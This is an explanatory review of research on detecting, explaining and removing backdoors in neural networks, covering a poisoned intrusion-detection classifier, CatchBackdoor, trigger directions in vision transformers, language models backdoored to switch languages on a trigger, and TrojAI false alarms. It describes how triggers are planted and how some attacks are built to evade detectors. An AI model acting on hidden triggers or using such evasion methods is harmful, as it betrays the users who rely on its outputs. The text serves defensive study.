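*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths with Application to Intrusion Detection* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses active paths to find and remove backdoors in a neural network that classifies computer traffic as benign or malicious. The assumed victim trains a model on a poisoned dataset from a public site such as Kaggle. The data came from simulated attacks on a small company's network and contained about 1.9 million flows (summaries of the traffic between two computers), of which about 3% were malicious. The classifier had 121 input features, three hidden layers and around 10,500 weights.

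The trigger used a packet's time-to-live, a counter that each router lowers by one. In the original data, the highest time-to-live in a flow was always between 62 and 64. Høyheim and colleagues set it to 66 in 1% of the flows and relabelled the malicious half of these as benign. In a second experiment, they also set the lowest time-to-live to 61.

Their method has four steps:

1. For each flow that the network classifies as benign, calculate every feature's contribution, φⱼ = βⱼxⱼ.
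2. Compress these lists of contributions to a few dimensions and group similar ones into clusters.
3. Treat the largest cluster as normal. For each feature, square the difference between its average contribution in that cluster and in another, and have an expert examine the features with the largest values.
4. Find the weights that connect the suspicious features to the first hidden layer and that flows in the suspicious cluster commonly use, and set them to zero.

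If a feature contributes 0.5 on average in the largest cluster and 4.5 in another, the squared difference is 16. A backdoor should produce a few large differences like this, because the trigger pushes every flow containing it towards "benign" in much the same way.

In the first experiment, the clustering produced two main groups, and the feature that differed most between them was the highest time-to-live. All 3,233 flows in the smaller cluster had a value of 66, as did only three flows in the larger one. The separation was weaker with the two-feature trigger. The smaller cluster contained 3,143 triggered flows, but another 430, about 12% of the total triggered flows, were in the larger one. The differences in contribution were also smaller, and Høyheim and colleagues suggest that the method may work less well when a trigger is spread over several features.

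For the removal step, they looked only at patterns of active neurons shared by more than 50 flows in a cluster, because the two clusters together might use every path. The table shows how often the network recognised malicious flows.

| Trigger | Malicious flows tested | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | Without trigger | 91.34% | 90.91% |
| One feature | With trigger | 5.19% | 90.91% |
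| Two features | Without trigger | 90.91% | 90.91% |
| Two features | With trigger | 0.00% | 90.48% |

The repair needed no retraining, and accuracy on benign flows without the trigger rose slightly. The percentages are consistent with a test on about 10,000 flows, 231 of them malicious. If so, the drop from 91.34% to 90.91% corresponds to one malicious flow.

The method worked, but the task was easy. No flow in the original data had a time-to-live of 66, so counting each feature's values would have exposed the trigger without any analysis of the network. A harder test would use values that are common individually and suspicious only in combination. Høyheim and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, used one synthetic dataset and did not compare their method with others.

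The most important limit is that the inspector needs data that contains the trigger. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no such data, as Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge. The method suits people who still have the data they trained their model on, and they don't need to know which samples are clean.

An expert must also decide what a cluster means, because the calculation cannot distinguish a backdoor from overfitting or from a strong but legitimate correlation. All three can make one feature dominate the answer. Here, an analyst would know that time-to-live alone should not be enough to classify traffic as benign. A cluster of medical records in which one blood test dominates would be harder to judge.

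The contribution formula also leaves out the constant β₀, which the 2025 paper includes. Høyheim and colleagues write the network's output as the sum of the contributions alone. In the toy example, the contributions add up to 72, although the neuron adds only 54 points. The omission doesn't affect the gradients, but a comparison of contributions leaves out any difference in β₀ between clusters. Such a comparison can also miss a trigger that sets a feature to zero, because that feature's contribution is then zero whatever its coefficient.

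### Shortcuts between early and late layers

Image classifiers have far more neurons and paths than the traffic classifier, so researchers have looked for simpler signs of a trigger's route. In *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared which neurons become active together. They expected a backdoor to link early neurons that recognise the trigger with late neurons that determine the answer.

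In one analysis, two neurons count as connected when 1 minus the correlation of their activations is below a threshold, even if no weight joins them directly. As the threshold rises, connections form loops, and later connections fill them in. A loop that appears at 0.2 and fills in at 0.5 has a persistence of 0.3. In 70 backdoored digit classifiers, the most persistent loop lasted longer on average than in 70 clean ones, and it often contained a strong link between an early and a late layer. Reese and colleagues include such shortcuts between layers among the backdoor signatures that TrojAI's research teams found in image classifiers.

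That comparison used triggered images. To build a practical detector, Zheng and colleagues instead took a few clean images, changed one pixel or small patch at a time, and recorded how the activations varied together. They then trained a second classifier to recognise backdoored models from 12 measurements of the loops. On their own digit and CIFAR-10 models, its AUC was between 0.89 and 0.97. On models from the first TrojAI round, it was 0.87 for one network design and 0.69 for another.

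The inspector needs a collection of models already labelled as clean or backdoored, but does not need the trigger. The loops are also weaker evidence of a route than active paths are, because two neurons can be correlated by responding to the same thing, without one influencing the other.

### CatchBackdoor

Another way to define a path is to keep only the neurons that matter most for one image. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) describes an early method of this kind, by Wang and colleagues, which learns a gate for each channel and uses the gates to identify the channels critical to an image. CatchBackdoor, the method of Jin and colleagues, ranks neurons by the slope of the loss instead, and then changes the image to look for a path that leads to the target class:

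1. Start with a clean image or random noise, and link the three neurons with the highest contributions in each layer.
2. Change the image slightly to increase those contributions, find the new path and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
3. Link the neurons that appeared most often during the search. This is the candidate path.
4. Calculate how each pixel affects the candidate path, and add the resulting pattern to the starting image at half strength.
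5. Do the same for many starting images, and flag the model if more than 50% of the altered images move to one class.

Jin and colleagues illustrate the process with a small digit classifier backdoored to output "9". They started with an image that the network classified as "0". In the eighth round, the top neuron in the fifth layer changed from number 68 to number 3, but the network still classified the image as "0". After 30 rounds, the top neuron in every layer matched the path of an image containing the real trigger, and the output was "9". A search that started from random noise, which the network classified as "2", reached the same path.

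In other tests, the overlap between the candidate path and the trigger's path, measured as in Attack to Defend, levelled off at about 0.6 after 35 rounds. The match in the example is therefore better than usual, but far from accidental.

Ordinary classes have paths too, so a path to a class does not by itself suggest a backdoor. When Jin and colleagues replaced the contributions along an image's top path with those of another digit's path, between 86% and 97% of the answers changed to that digit, compared with roughly 10% for randomly chosen neurons. The sign of a backdoor is that searches from many different images end in the same class. In a clean digit classifier, the answers during the search stayed spread fairly evenly over the ten digits.

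The table shows the average share of altered images that moved to the target class, for a VGG-16 network trained on ten animal classes from ImageNet. The Hidden Trigger attack uses poisoned training images that do not visibly contain the trigger, while ABE and DFST are attacks designed to evade detectors. A dash means the method missed the backdoor.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | CatchBackdoor |
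|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 81.4% | 89.0% | 90.2% |
| SIG | 54.2% | 87.2% | 88.4% |
| Hidden Trigger | – | – | 76.4% |
| ABE | – | – | 79.0% |
| DFST | – | – | 54.8% |

CatchBackdoor also detected patches of very different sizes. On CIFAR-10, the share was 93.6% for a 3-by-3-pixel patch and 70.2% for a 22-by-22 one, which covers nearly half the image. Neural Cleanse failed on patches of 10 by 10 pixels or larger. When CatchBackdoor started from random noise instead of clean images, the share was still between 60.4% and 90.2%, so the method can work without any data.

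These percentages are not detection rates, and an average of 54.8% is so close to the 50% cutoff that individual DFST models could easily fall below it. To check the cutoff, Jin and colleagues tested 50 clean and 50 backdoored models and reported an AUC usually above 0.9 for cutoffs between 40% and 60%. For a fixed cutoff, AUC equals the average of the share of backdoored models caught and the share of clean models passed, so a value of 0.9 could mean the method caught every backdoored model and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones.

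The search assumes one trigger and one target class. It failed on Marksman, an attack that lets the attacker choose the target class at the time of use, perhaps because the network has many trigger paths and the searches do not converge. It was also weaker than K-Arm on some attacks that leave the training labels correct. The shares tended to be lower in deeper networks, where Jin and colleagues suspect redundant neurons obscure the path.

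CatchBackdoor also tests attacks designed to defeat its own method. One attack trained the network to even out the contributions of neurons in the same layer, and another made the contributions on triggered images resemble those on clean images. The method still moved over 85% of images to the target class. But the attacks controlled only five neurons per layer, so an attacker might do better by controlling more.

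Jin and colleagues also ran CatchBackdoor on 200 public models that classify faces by age or gender. It flagged several, some of which also got relatively high scores from Neural Cleanse and another detector, ABS. Nobody knows whether these models contained planted backdoors or natural vulnerabilities. For the gender models, a 50% cutoff is also hard to interpret, because there are only two classes.

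### A single direction in vision transformers

Karayalçin and colleagues studied how a network represents a trigger that is already known. They used vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and keep a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. An extra classification token collects information from the others, and its final value determines the predicted class. Each of the network's 12 blocks performs a computation on the tokens and adds the result to them.

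Like Abad and colleagues, they averaged the difference in activations between triggered and clean copies of the same images. They calculated this direction, r, in every layer, then tested whether it causes the backdoor's behaviour or only accompanies it. The main tests used 33 models whose triggers worked on at least 90% of images. For each model, they picked the layer where r began to have the strongest effect.

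Adding r to the activations of all tokens in clean images made the network assign 93.7% of the images to the target class. Subtracting r from the activations of all tokens in triggered images restored the correct answer for 53.8%. Changing only the classification token lowered these rates to 67.6% and 21.3%.

They also removed the direction from the weights. If r has been scaled to length 1 and W is a matrix of weights that writes to the tokens, the new weights are

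W_new = W − r rᵀ W

The second term is the part of the output that points along r. If r is (1, 0) and a block would have added (5, 2) to a token, the edited block adds (0, 2). The edit reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. The share of triggered images classified correctly rose from 2.1% to 64.7%. The attack success rate fell below 5% for every attack except Blend, whose trigger still worked on 53.9% of images in one CIFAR-100 network.

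Average accuracy fell only slightly, but accuracy on the target class could fall much further. In a CIFAR-100 network with a TrojanNN backdoor, whose trigger the attacker designs to excite chosen neurons, the recognition rate for genuine target-class images fell from 90% to zero. With BPP, it fell from 73% to 38%. The target is only one of 100 classes, so losing it completely lowers average accuracy by about one point. In these networks, r evidently contained much of the ordinary direction for the target class as well as the trigger's own. The damage was smaller in a Tiny-ImageNet network with the same TrojanNN attack, where recognition of the target class fell only from 92% to 88% and the trigger worked on just 0.8% of images.

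### Where patch and distributed triggers appear

The layer in which the trigger reaches the classification token depends on the type of trigger. Patches such as BadNets and TrojanNN occupy a fixed position, and Blend puts a different part of one picture at each position. The earliest layers represent these parts in separate tokens. Adding r to all the tokens in these layers is enough to activate the backdoor, because it supplies the right signal at each position, but adding it to the classification token alone has little effect until later layers.

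WaNet, BPP and SSBA make small changes across the whole image; SSBA does this by adding a faint pattern computed for each image. The network can detect these changes in each patch separately, so information about the trigger reaches the classification token earlier. With SSBA, it arrived around the fifth or sixth layer on all three datasets. With WaNet and BPP, adding one fixed r to all tokens in the earliest layers does not fully activate the backdoor, because the trigger changes the pixels differently in each image.

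The change usually took place over two or three layers, and the same attack behaved similarly at different poisoning rates. Smaller tests of BadNets and WaNet on two other transformer designs gave similar results. A method that examines only one layer could therefore detect one kind of trigger and miss another.

Karayalçin and colleagues used this difference to build a detector that needs neither the trigger nor any images. It measures how strongly the weights of the early layers align with each class's direction in the final layer and flags a class that stands out, which takes about a minute per model. It detected WaNet and BPP easily, was borderline on SSBA, and did not work at all on patches such as TrojanNN. The result also depended on the number of layers and the threshold, which an inspector would have to choose without knowing the attack.

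### Do adversarial perturbations follow the same direction?

Knowing the direction r lets researchers test the shortcut hypothesis inside the network. In their untargeted PGD test on clean images, Karayalçin and colleagues compared r with the change each perturbation caused in the classification token. The table shows the average cosine similarities in the seventh layer for CIFAR-100 networks with 10% of the training data poisoned. Each row covers 3,200 images.

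| Backdoor | Images that reached the target class | Their similarity to r | Similarity of the other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 243 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| TrojanNN | 22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| WaNet | 128 | 0.72 | −0.18 |
| BPP | 1,327 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Input-Aware | 0 | – | 0.02 or less |

PGD thus came close to the trigger's path with WaNet and BPP, but not with patches, which it cannot reproduce within its perturbation budget. For BadNets, the similarity of the images that reached the target class rose to 0.29 in the last layer, but a shared label could explain this. A shared label is less likely to explain the WaNet and BPP results in the seventh layer, though r may include part of the ordinary direction for the target class there too.

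An attacker can make the shortcut much harder for PGD to find by poisoning less data. In a Tiny-ImageNet network with SSBA and 10% poisoning, 2,224 of the 3,200 perturbed images reached the target class, with a similarity of 0.81 in the sixth layer. With 5% poisoning, only 123 did, and their similarity was 0.30.

Karayalçin and colleagues also started from triggered images and ran 15 steps of PGD away from the target class. About 20% to 50% of the images returned to their original class. The perturbations moved strongly against r in the later layers, even when the image ended up in a different wrong class. Leaving the target class could cause that movement by itself. But on CIFAR-10, the similarity in the sixth layer was already −0.73 for WaNet and only −0.13 for BadNets, so PGD seems to cancel a distributed trigger in earlier layers than it cancels a patch.

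### Separate paths and shared ones

An inspector cannot always cut out a "hidden path" without affecting the rest of the network, although the phrase suggests otherwise. The damage to the target class in some vision transformers shows this, and two studies of language models also suggest it. Both studies examined models whose developers had trained them to switch from English to another language when a trigger appears.

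*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the trigger's representation forms in the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers. Attention heads move information between words, and some of those that process the trigger also handle ordinary French and German. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated the features that recognise the trigger from those that control the switch in language, and likewise found that the backdoor uses components the model already had for language.

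A backdoor that makes a model switch to French may reuse more of the existing network than other backdoors do, because the model can already produce French and the backdoor only has to turn it on. But an image classifier also already has neurons that lead to the target class, which a backdoor could reuse. The only part specific to a backdoor may be the early stage that detects the trigger, which clean images tend not to activate.

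### Discovering a backdoor or explaining a known one

| Method | What the inspector needs | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Active paths | A piecewise linear network, data that include the trigger and an expert | Discover a trigger in the data and remove its weights |
| Loops of correlated neurons | A few clean images and many models labelled clean or backdoored | Discover that a model is suspicious |
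| CatchBackdoor | Full access and clean images or noise | Discover a likely target class and a candidate pattern |
| Backdoor direction | Full access and the trigger itself | Explain and remove a known backdoor |
| Weight alignment in transformers | The weights | Discover some distributed triggers, but not patches |

The 6.7% figure does not describe a defence that an inspector could use on an unknown model, because, as Karayalçin and colleagues point out, the inspector would first have to reconstruct the trigger. CatchBackdoor or trigger inversion could supply a candidate, and the inspector could then calculate r from images with and without it.

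Removing r would then test whether the pattern works through that direction, but not whether anyone planted the pattern. A universal perturbation also changes the activations of a clean model, and the average change defines a direction in the same way. If removing that direction stopped the perturbation from working, the result could look just like a successful backdoor repair.

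## Separating planted backdoors from ordinary brittleness

A natural vulnerability is a weakness that nobody planted, in which some pattern makes a clean model assign many different images to one wrong class. These weaknesses cause many of the false alarms in trigger inversion. Most clues to a pattern's origin overlap between clean and backdoored models, and some researchers argue that no test can tell the two apart without assumptions about the data or the attack.

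### Working triggers in models nobody attacked

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports a search of 56 public models for natural versions of known backdoor attacks. Forty were image classifiers, 14 processed text and two analysed computer programs. The search found 315 natural vulnerabilities, with at least one in every model.

The search works like trigger inversion but covers more kinds of trigger. For a patch, it optimises a mask and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does. For a trigger that changes the whole image, such as a colour filter, it trains a small convolutional layer to transform the image. Tao and colleagues counted a pattern only if it was no larger than the trigger in the corresponding planted attack. They usually searched with 100 images for CIFAR-10 models and 300 for ImageNet models, then measured success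 on the whole test set.

In one clean ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the image sent 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. The planted patch used for comparison, in another model, covered 4.6%. A small working patch does not prove that a model has a backdoor. But this comparison exaggerates how much weaker the clean model is, because an optimiser had shrunk the clean model's patch, while the attacker had simply chosen the planted one. A search of the backdoored model might also have found a smaller patch. Xiang and colleagues, for example, recovered a chessboard pattern much fainter than the one in the training data.

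The table shows how well natural triggers of several types worked on 20 clean CIFAR-10 models. For each model, Tao and colleagues tried five or six target classes and reported the highest success rate.

| Trigger type | Average success rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 88.3% | 75.9–95.5% |
| Blend | 86.4% | 61.3–99.9% |
| SIG (stripes) | 68.7% | 39.3–86.3% |
| Input-Aware | 57.7% | 37.5–82.1% |
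| WaNet (warping) | 31.5% | 18.9–46.4% |
| Composite | 99.95% | 99.9–100% |

The composite result is unsurprising, because that trigger replaces half the image with part of a picture from another class. A person might not agree that the altered image still belongs to the original class. The low WaNet figures are more useful to an inspector. Tao and colleagues explain that warps like WaNet's do not occur in ordinary photographs, so normal training would not lead a clean model to link them to a class. A warp that works on nearly every image is therefore much more suspicious than a patch that does.

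Text models have similar weaknesses. Adding the word "tomatoes" flipped a clean model's judgement of about 90% of the film reviews in two test sets. All 14 text models had triggers of at most ten words that worked more than 80% of the time.

### False alarms in the second TrojAI round

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, studied how natural vulnerabilities mislead detectors in the TrojAI competition. They say that up to 40% of the 552 clean training models in round 2 had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. Their own scanner, ABS, stimulates neurons to guess possible target classes and then optimises a patch for each. With a maximum patch size of 900 pixels, it wrongly flagged 218 of these models, or 39.5%, which matches the 40% figure.

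Many of these false alarms came from how the testers made the data. The models classified synthetic traffic signs, and some classes differed only in a small symbol. In one clean model, two such classes were both blue octagons. ABS found a patch that resembled the target class's symbol, so the "trigger" turned one sign into something like the other. The same can happen with photographs. In a clean ImageNet classifier, a 25-by-25-pixel patch resembling the eyes and beak of a junco made the model classify 78% of hummingbird images as juncos.

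A stricter size limit would prevent some false alarms but miss large triggers. The planted polygons in round 2 covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. With a limit of 3,200, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. Liu and colleagues say that sensitivity scores also cause false alarms, because a clean model that must separate two very similar classes can be as sensitive to perturbations as a backdoored one.

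### The symmetry test

EX-RAY takes a trigger that another scanner has found and checks whether the trigger's effect comes from adding the target class's ordinary features. It compares the neurons that distinguish the original class from the target class with the neurons that the trigger changes.

Let g(x) be the activations of a chosen layer for image x, and let h be the rest of the network. For an image x_V from the original class V and an image x_T from the target class T, EX-RAY looks for a mask M, with one value between 0 and 1 for each neuron or channel, that satisfies two conditions:

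h((1 − M)·g(x_V) + M·g(x_T)) returns T

h((1 − M)·g(x_T) + M·g(x_V)) returns V

Copying the masked activations from one image to the other must swap the answers in both directions. A mask that covers the whole layer always works, so the program looks for the working mask with the smallest sum. It does this over many pairs of images, so the mask describes the two classes rather than two particular images.

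The program finds one mask, M₁, for clean images of the two classes. It then finds another, M₂, for images of the original class with and without the trigger. EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural if

sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > β · min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂))

where min(M₁, M₂) takes the smaller value for each neuron and β is a cutoff between 0 and 1. Suppose M₁ is (1, 0.5, 0, 0). A trigger with the mask (0.8, 0.5, 0, 0.2) has an overlap of 1.3 out of a possible 1.5, or 87%, and looks natural. One with the mask (0, 0.2, 1, 0.3) has an overlap of only 0.2 out of 1.5, or 13%, because it relies mainly on a neuron that does not help to separate the classes.

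If the overlap is low, EX-RAY also tests whether the two masks are interchangeable. If exchanging them still swaps the answers for more than 80% of images, it classifies the trigger as natural. It classifies the model as clean if every trigger the scanner found is natural.

The swap has to work both ways because a trigger can hide features of the original class instead of adding features of the target class. Copying activations in only one direction can miss this. In round 2, the full test still flagged 198 of the 276 models with polygon backdoors, while a version that copied only from the target class to the original class still flagged 157. Each wrongly flagged 19 clean models.

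The table shows how many models ABS flagged before and after EX-RAY removed the triggers it classified as natural. Each clean set appears twice because ABS searches for polygon and filter triggers separately.

| TrojAI training set | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 |
| Round 2, filters | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 |
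| Round 3, polygons | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 |
| Round 3, filters | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 |
| Round 4, polygons | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 |
| Round 4, filters | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 |

EX-RAY removed most of the false alarms, but it also dismissed many real backdoors. Among the round 2 polygon models, it cleared 56 of the 254 that ABS had correctly flagged. Liu and colleagues had set ABS to produce many candidate triggers, so the counts before EX-RAY are high. They tuned the whole system on the training models for use on the competition's test sets, whose answers they did not know. On those test sets, adding EX-RAY raised the AUC from 0.736 to 0.892 in round 2 and from 0.549 to 0.902 in round 4.

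EX-RAY also reduced the number of clean models that Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged in round 2 from 332 to 73, out of 552, but the number of backdoored models detected fell from 180 to 127.

EX-RAY assumes that an ordinary weakness resembles the real difference between two classes and that a planted trigger does not. This assumption failed in two models. In one clean model, two classes were so alike that almost any perturbation could switch the answer. The patch ABS found did not resemble the real difference between the classes, so EX-RAY labeled it as planted. In a backdoored model, the trigger was a red polygon, and the two classes differed mainly in whether their borders were red or white. EX-RAY labeled the polygon as an ordinary feature and the model as clean. An attacker could exploit this by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class.

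Liu and colleagues tried a related attack, training a CIFAR-10 network to give triggered images activations like those of the target class. At the attack's strongest usable setting, the trigger worked on 97% of images. The detector still flagged the backdoored model, but it also flagged 13 of 20 clean models. The network's accuracy on clean images fell to 82%, from 89% at the weakest setting.

### Clean models that misled several teams

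TrojAI's testers made their own count of possible natural vulnerabilities. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues took each team's best submission and listed the clean test models that at least half the teams had misjudged as backdoored. In rounds 1 to 12, these candidates made up 1% to 14% of each round's clean models, and 126 of 1,730 overall.

In Round 2, only two of the 72 clean models, or 3%, were candidates. Liu and colleagues' figure of up to 40% is higher mainly because it counts the training models in which one scanner, set to accept large patches, found a working pattern. The testers counted models that still misled at least half the teams after those teams had tuned their detectors on labelled examples. A model can have a natural vulnerability and still pass if the detectors have learned to discount it, as EX-RAY is designed to do. The small test set cannot explain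 the gap, since a true rate of 40% would almost never produce only two cases in 72.

Neither count measures how many clean models have an exploitable weakness. A scanner may raise a false alarm because it found a pattern that works only on the few images it searched. Some of the testers' candidates may be coincidences. If four teams each misjudged 15% of clean models independently, two or more teams would misjudge the same model in about 11% of cases, even if those models were no weaker than the others.

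To find what the candidates had in common, Reese and colleagues compared them with 10,000 random, equally sized groups of clean models on each setting used to build the models. In round 4, only the strength of adversarial training stood out. The candidates usually had the largest perturbation budget available, although many other models with large budgets were not candidates. Round 5 candidates also tended to have larger budgets, and half of them were trained on Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 possible datasets.

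According to Liu and colleagues, IARPA introduced adversarial training in round 3 to suppress natural triggers, and ABS did produce fewer false alarms in round 3 than in round 2 at the same patch size. Adversarial training may remove many small triggers and still make a clean model look unusual to detectors, but the evidence for the second effect is weak. Round 4 had only six candidates, and when many settings are tested at a 95% threshold, about one in 20 will stand out by chance.

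The testers also tried to measure natural vulnerability directly. They trained a vision transformer on more than a million satellite photographs and tested whether its error rate changed with the time of day, season, location or cloud cover. For a given class, they compared the error rate p in n images that had some property with the rate p′ in n′ images that did not:

z = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

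where p* is the error rate in both groups combined. For military facilities, images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning had a very different error rate from the rest, with a z of −14.3. This is strong evidence of a difference, but z depends heavily on the number of images. Error rates of 40% and 30% give a z of 3.3 with 500 images in each group and 10.5 with 5,000. The testers also tried many time windows and reported the most extreme result. They had not yet tested whether models with high scores cause more false alarms.

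### Searching for patches in the round 11 models

Reese and colleagues tested more directly whether clean models contain patches that behave like TrojAI's planted triggers. They used models from round 11, the last round with image classifiers. These models recognised traffic signs in 256-by-256-pixel images. The planted triggers were polygons on the sign or filters over the whole image. Many of the models had some adversarial training against small changes to the whole image, which does not necessarily protect against patches.

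The testers made the patches realistic by recreating the process that generated the training images, which put the trigger on the sign before adding effects such as rain and fog. They then optimised each patch to cause errors that were consistent across images. They tried two positions and three sizes.

| Position | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background, top right corner | 48 pixels | 32 pixels | 16 pixels |
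| On the sign | 50–75% of its area | 35–50% | 5–15% |

The small patches on the sign most closely matched the planted polygons. For each model and type of patch, the testers ran the search five times, each time with a random start and a random original class. They recorded the median and highest success rates.

Large background patches worked consistently well on clean and backdoored models, probably because the models treated them as the main sign in the picture. Medium ones were slightly less successful and varied more. Small background patches usually had a median success rate below 20%, although some attacks on some models did much better. Patches on the sign also became less reliable as they shrank, but small ones worked better on the sign than in the background.

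Patch success rates had similar distributions in clean and backdoored models, and were slightly lower on average in the backdoored ones. The main difference was at the top of the range, where some small and medium patches on the sign had higher success rates in backdoored models than any did in clean ones.

Many of these unusually successful patches reproduced a planted trigger. The testers examined small sign patches that worked on more than 80% of images in backdoored models. Where the original class had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches led to the same wrong class as that trigger, and most looked like it. Where it had none, 18% led to the target class of a trigger planted for another class. After the testers removed every patch that shared an original or target class with a planted trigger, the distributions for clean and backdoored models were similar for all six types of patch.

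They also replaced the optimised patterns with solid black, random noise or an unfamiliar traffic sign. When the patch was in the background, black and noise had no effect at any size, and the unfamiliar sign did much worse than an optimised patch. When the patch was on the sign, black was the most effective of the three, perhaps because it covered important details. Small patches with noise or the unfamiliar sign almost always succeeded less than 10% of the time. The optimised pattern always worked best, so covering part of the sign does not fully explain why the clean models failed.

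Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities are less severe than planted triggers, which TrojAI had designed to work almost every time. But the sentence supporting this is unclear. They write that no small sign patch "having the same source or target label as an intentional trigger" exceeded 80%. Read literally, this contradicts their finding that many patches above 80% shared such labels. They may have meant patches that shared neither label, but if the 18% figure covers only patches above 80%, the other 82% of those patches would contradict this reading too. The experiment supports a difference between reliable planted triggers and typical natural patches, but not a firm limit of 80%. Tao and colleagues found natural patches above that level in most of their CIFAR-10 models.

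### Possible signs of intent

A pattern's size is weak evidence of its origin, because an attacker can choose a large trigger and a clean model can respond to a small one. The fairest comparison runs the same search on clean and backdoored models. Liu and colleagues did this with five CIFAR-10 models of each kind, and the recovered triggers had an average size of 25.8 for the clean models and 19 for the backdoored ones. The gap and the sample are both too small to give a useful cutoff. Comparing sizes between classes of the same model is better, but it fails when two classes naturally look alike.

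A high success rate is more informative if the inspector knows the usual rate for clean models of the same kind. A small patch that works on 99% of new traffic-sign images would be unusual in round 11, but less surprising in a CIFAR-10 classifier, where natural patches reached 95.5%. A low rate does not show that a model is clean, since the WaNet backdoors that Abad and colleagues planted worked on only about 54% to 87% of images.

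Planted triggers also tend to lead to the same class whatever else is in the image. *UNICORN* (2023) attributes this to the trigger overriding the activations produced by the rest of the image. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) uses a related property to find the target class, by computing a perturbation for each possible class and adding it to other clean images. In backdoored classifiers, the perturbation for the true target class worked well on the other images, while those for normal classes barely worked. This identifies the target class in a model already known to have a backdoor, but does not by itself show that a backdoor exists.

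A harder test is whether the trigger still determines the prediction when the image is blended with other pictures, as the detection method STRIP does. Tao and colleagues applied STRIP to natural triggers in 20 clean ImageNet models. For patches that worked on images of every class, STRIP missed fewer than 20% of the triggered images in only three models. They explain that natural triggers rely on features the model normally uses, which features from the other pictures can outweigh. A trigger that survives blending is therefore more likely to be planted, but faint planted triggers may not survive it either.

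The exact appearance of a trigger is weaker evidence. Abad and colleagues assume that a planted trigger doesn't have to be copied precisely, since an attacker needs it to work after the image has been compressed or resized. They also conclude that detection is easier than people thought, because an inspector only has to find some perturbation that activates the backdoor, not the original trigger. That helps only if the inspector can tell the backdoor's route from an ordinary route to the same class. In round 11, replacing the optimised pattern stopped most patches from working in both kinds of model, so dependence on the pattern did not distinguish them.

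Testing the pattern on independently trained models may be the most useful check. Tao and colleagues created natural triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models and tried them on five others with different designs. Most worked on more than 70% of images, and the least successful still worked on about half. They conclude that natural vulnerabilities come largely from the training data, which the models shared. The planted triggers of Abad and colleagues worked no better than chance on clean models. So a pattern is probably natural if it works on several unrelated clean models, and more likely to be planted if it works only on the suspect model.

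The transfer rates may overstate how often natural triggers transfer in general, because the search required each one to work on three models at once. A weakness peculiar to one clean model would not transfer and could look planted. If an attacker poisoned a public dataset, all models trained on it could respond to the same trigger, and an inspector might mistake the backdoor for a natural feature of the data.

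A weakness that repair removes easily, with little loss of accuracy, is more likely to be planted, although the evidence comes from few models. Liu and colleagues trained their ten models on images carrying the recovered triggers, with the correct labels, and then searched for triggers again. Average trigger size rose from 19 to 97 in the backdoored models but only from 25.8 to 60.2 in the clean ones. Tao and colleagues likewise found that pruning methods such as ANP hardly affected natural vulnerabilities.

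### When backdoors are rare

If one model in 100 has a backdoor, most warnings from even a good detector will be false. If the detector flags 95% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones, only about 16% of the models it flags have a backdoor.

In the round 2 results for polygon triggers, ABS alone detected 92% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 39.5% of the clean ones. If one model in 100 were backdoored, only 2.3% of its warnings would be correct. Adding EX-RAY reduces detection to 72% and false positives to 3.4%, so 17% of the warnings would be correct, over seven times the share for ABS alone.

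A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the inspector tests every model with two detectors, each with the 95% and 5% rates above, and flags only those that fail both. If the errors are independent, about 78% of the flagged models have a backdoor. If the same natural vulnerabilities cause false alarms in both detectors, the figure could stay close to 16%. Two trigger-inversion methods are likely to share many errors because both search for small patterns that change the classifier's output on many images.

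The independent-model check could add different information. Suppose, using invented rates, that a planted pattern fails on other clean models 95% of the time and a natural one fails 20% of the time. For a model with a 16% chance of having a backdoor, such a failure raises the chance to about 48%, so even a fairly strong second test would leave the inspector with roughly even odds. Nobody has measured the actual rates on a large collection of models.

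### Is a planted feature different from a natural one?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that imperfect tests are only part of the problem, because without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is just another feature that predicts a class. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged, so every altered image was still correctly labelled. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the model towards "cat".

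Other triggers work on models that no one has tampered with. Adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ordinary ImageNet model output "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10. Reese and colleagues give the practical example of a model that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. It might misclassify a military base that has a pitch, so someone could build one there to cause the error.

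Two identical datasets could contain many cats wearing hats, one because an attacker added the hats and the other because a photographer liked dressing up cats. The same training procedure would produce the same model from both, so no examination of the model could reveal which dataset it came from.

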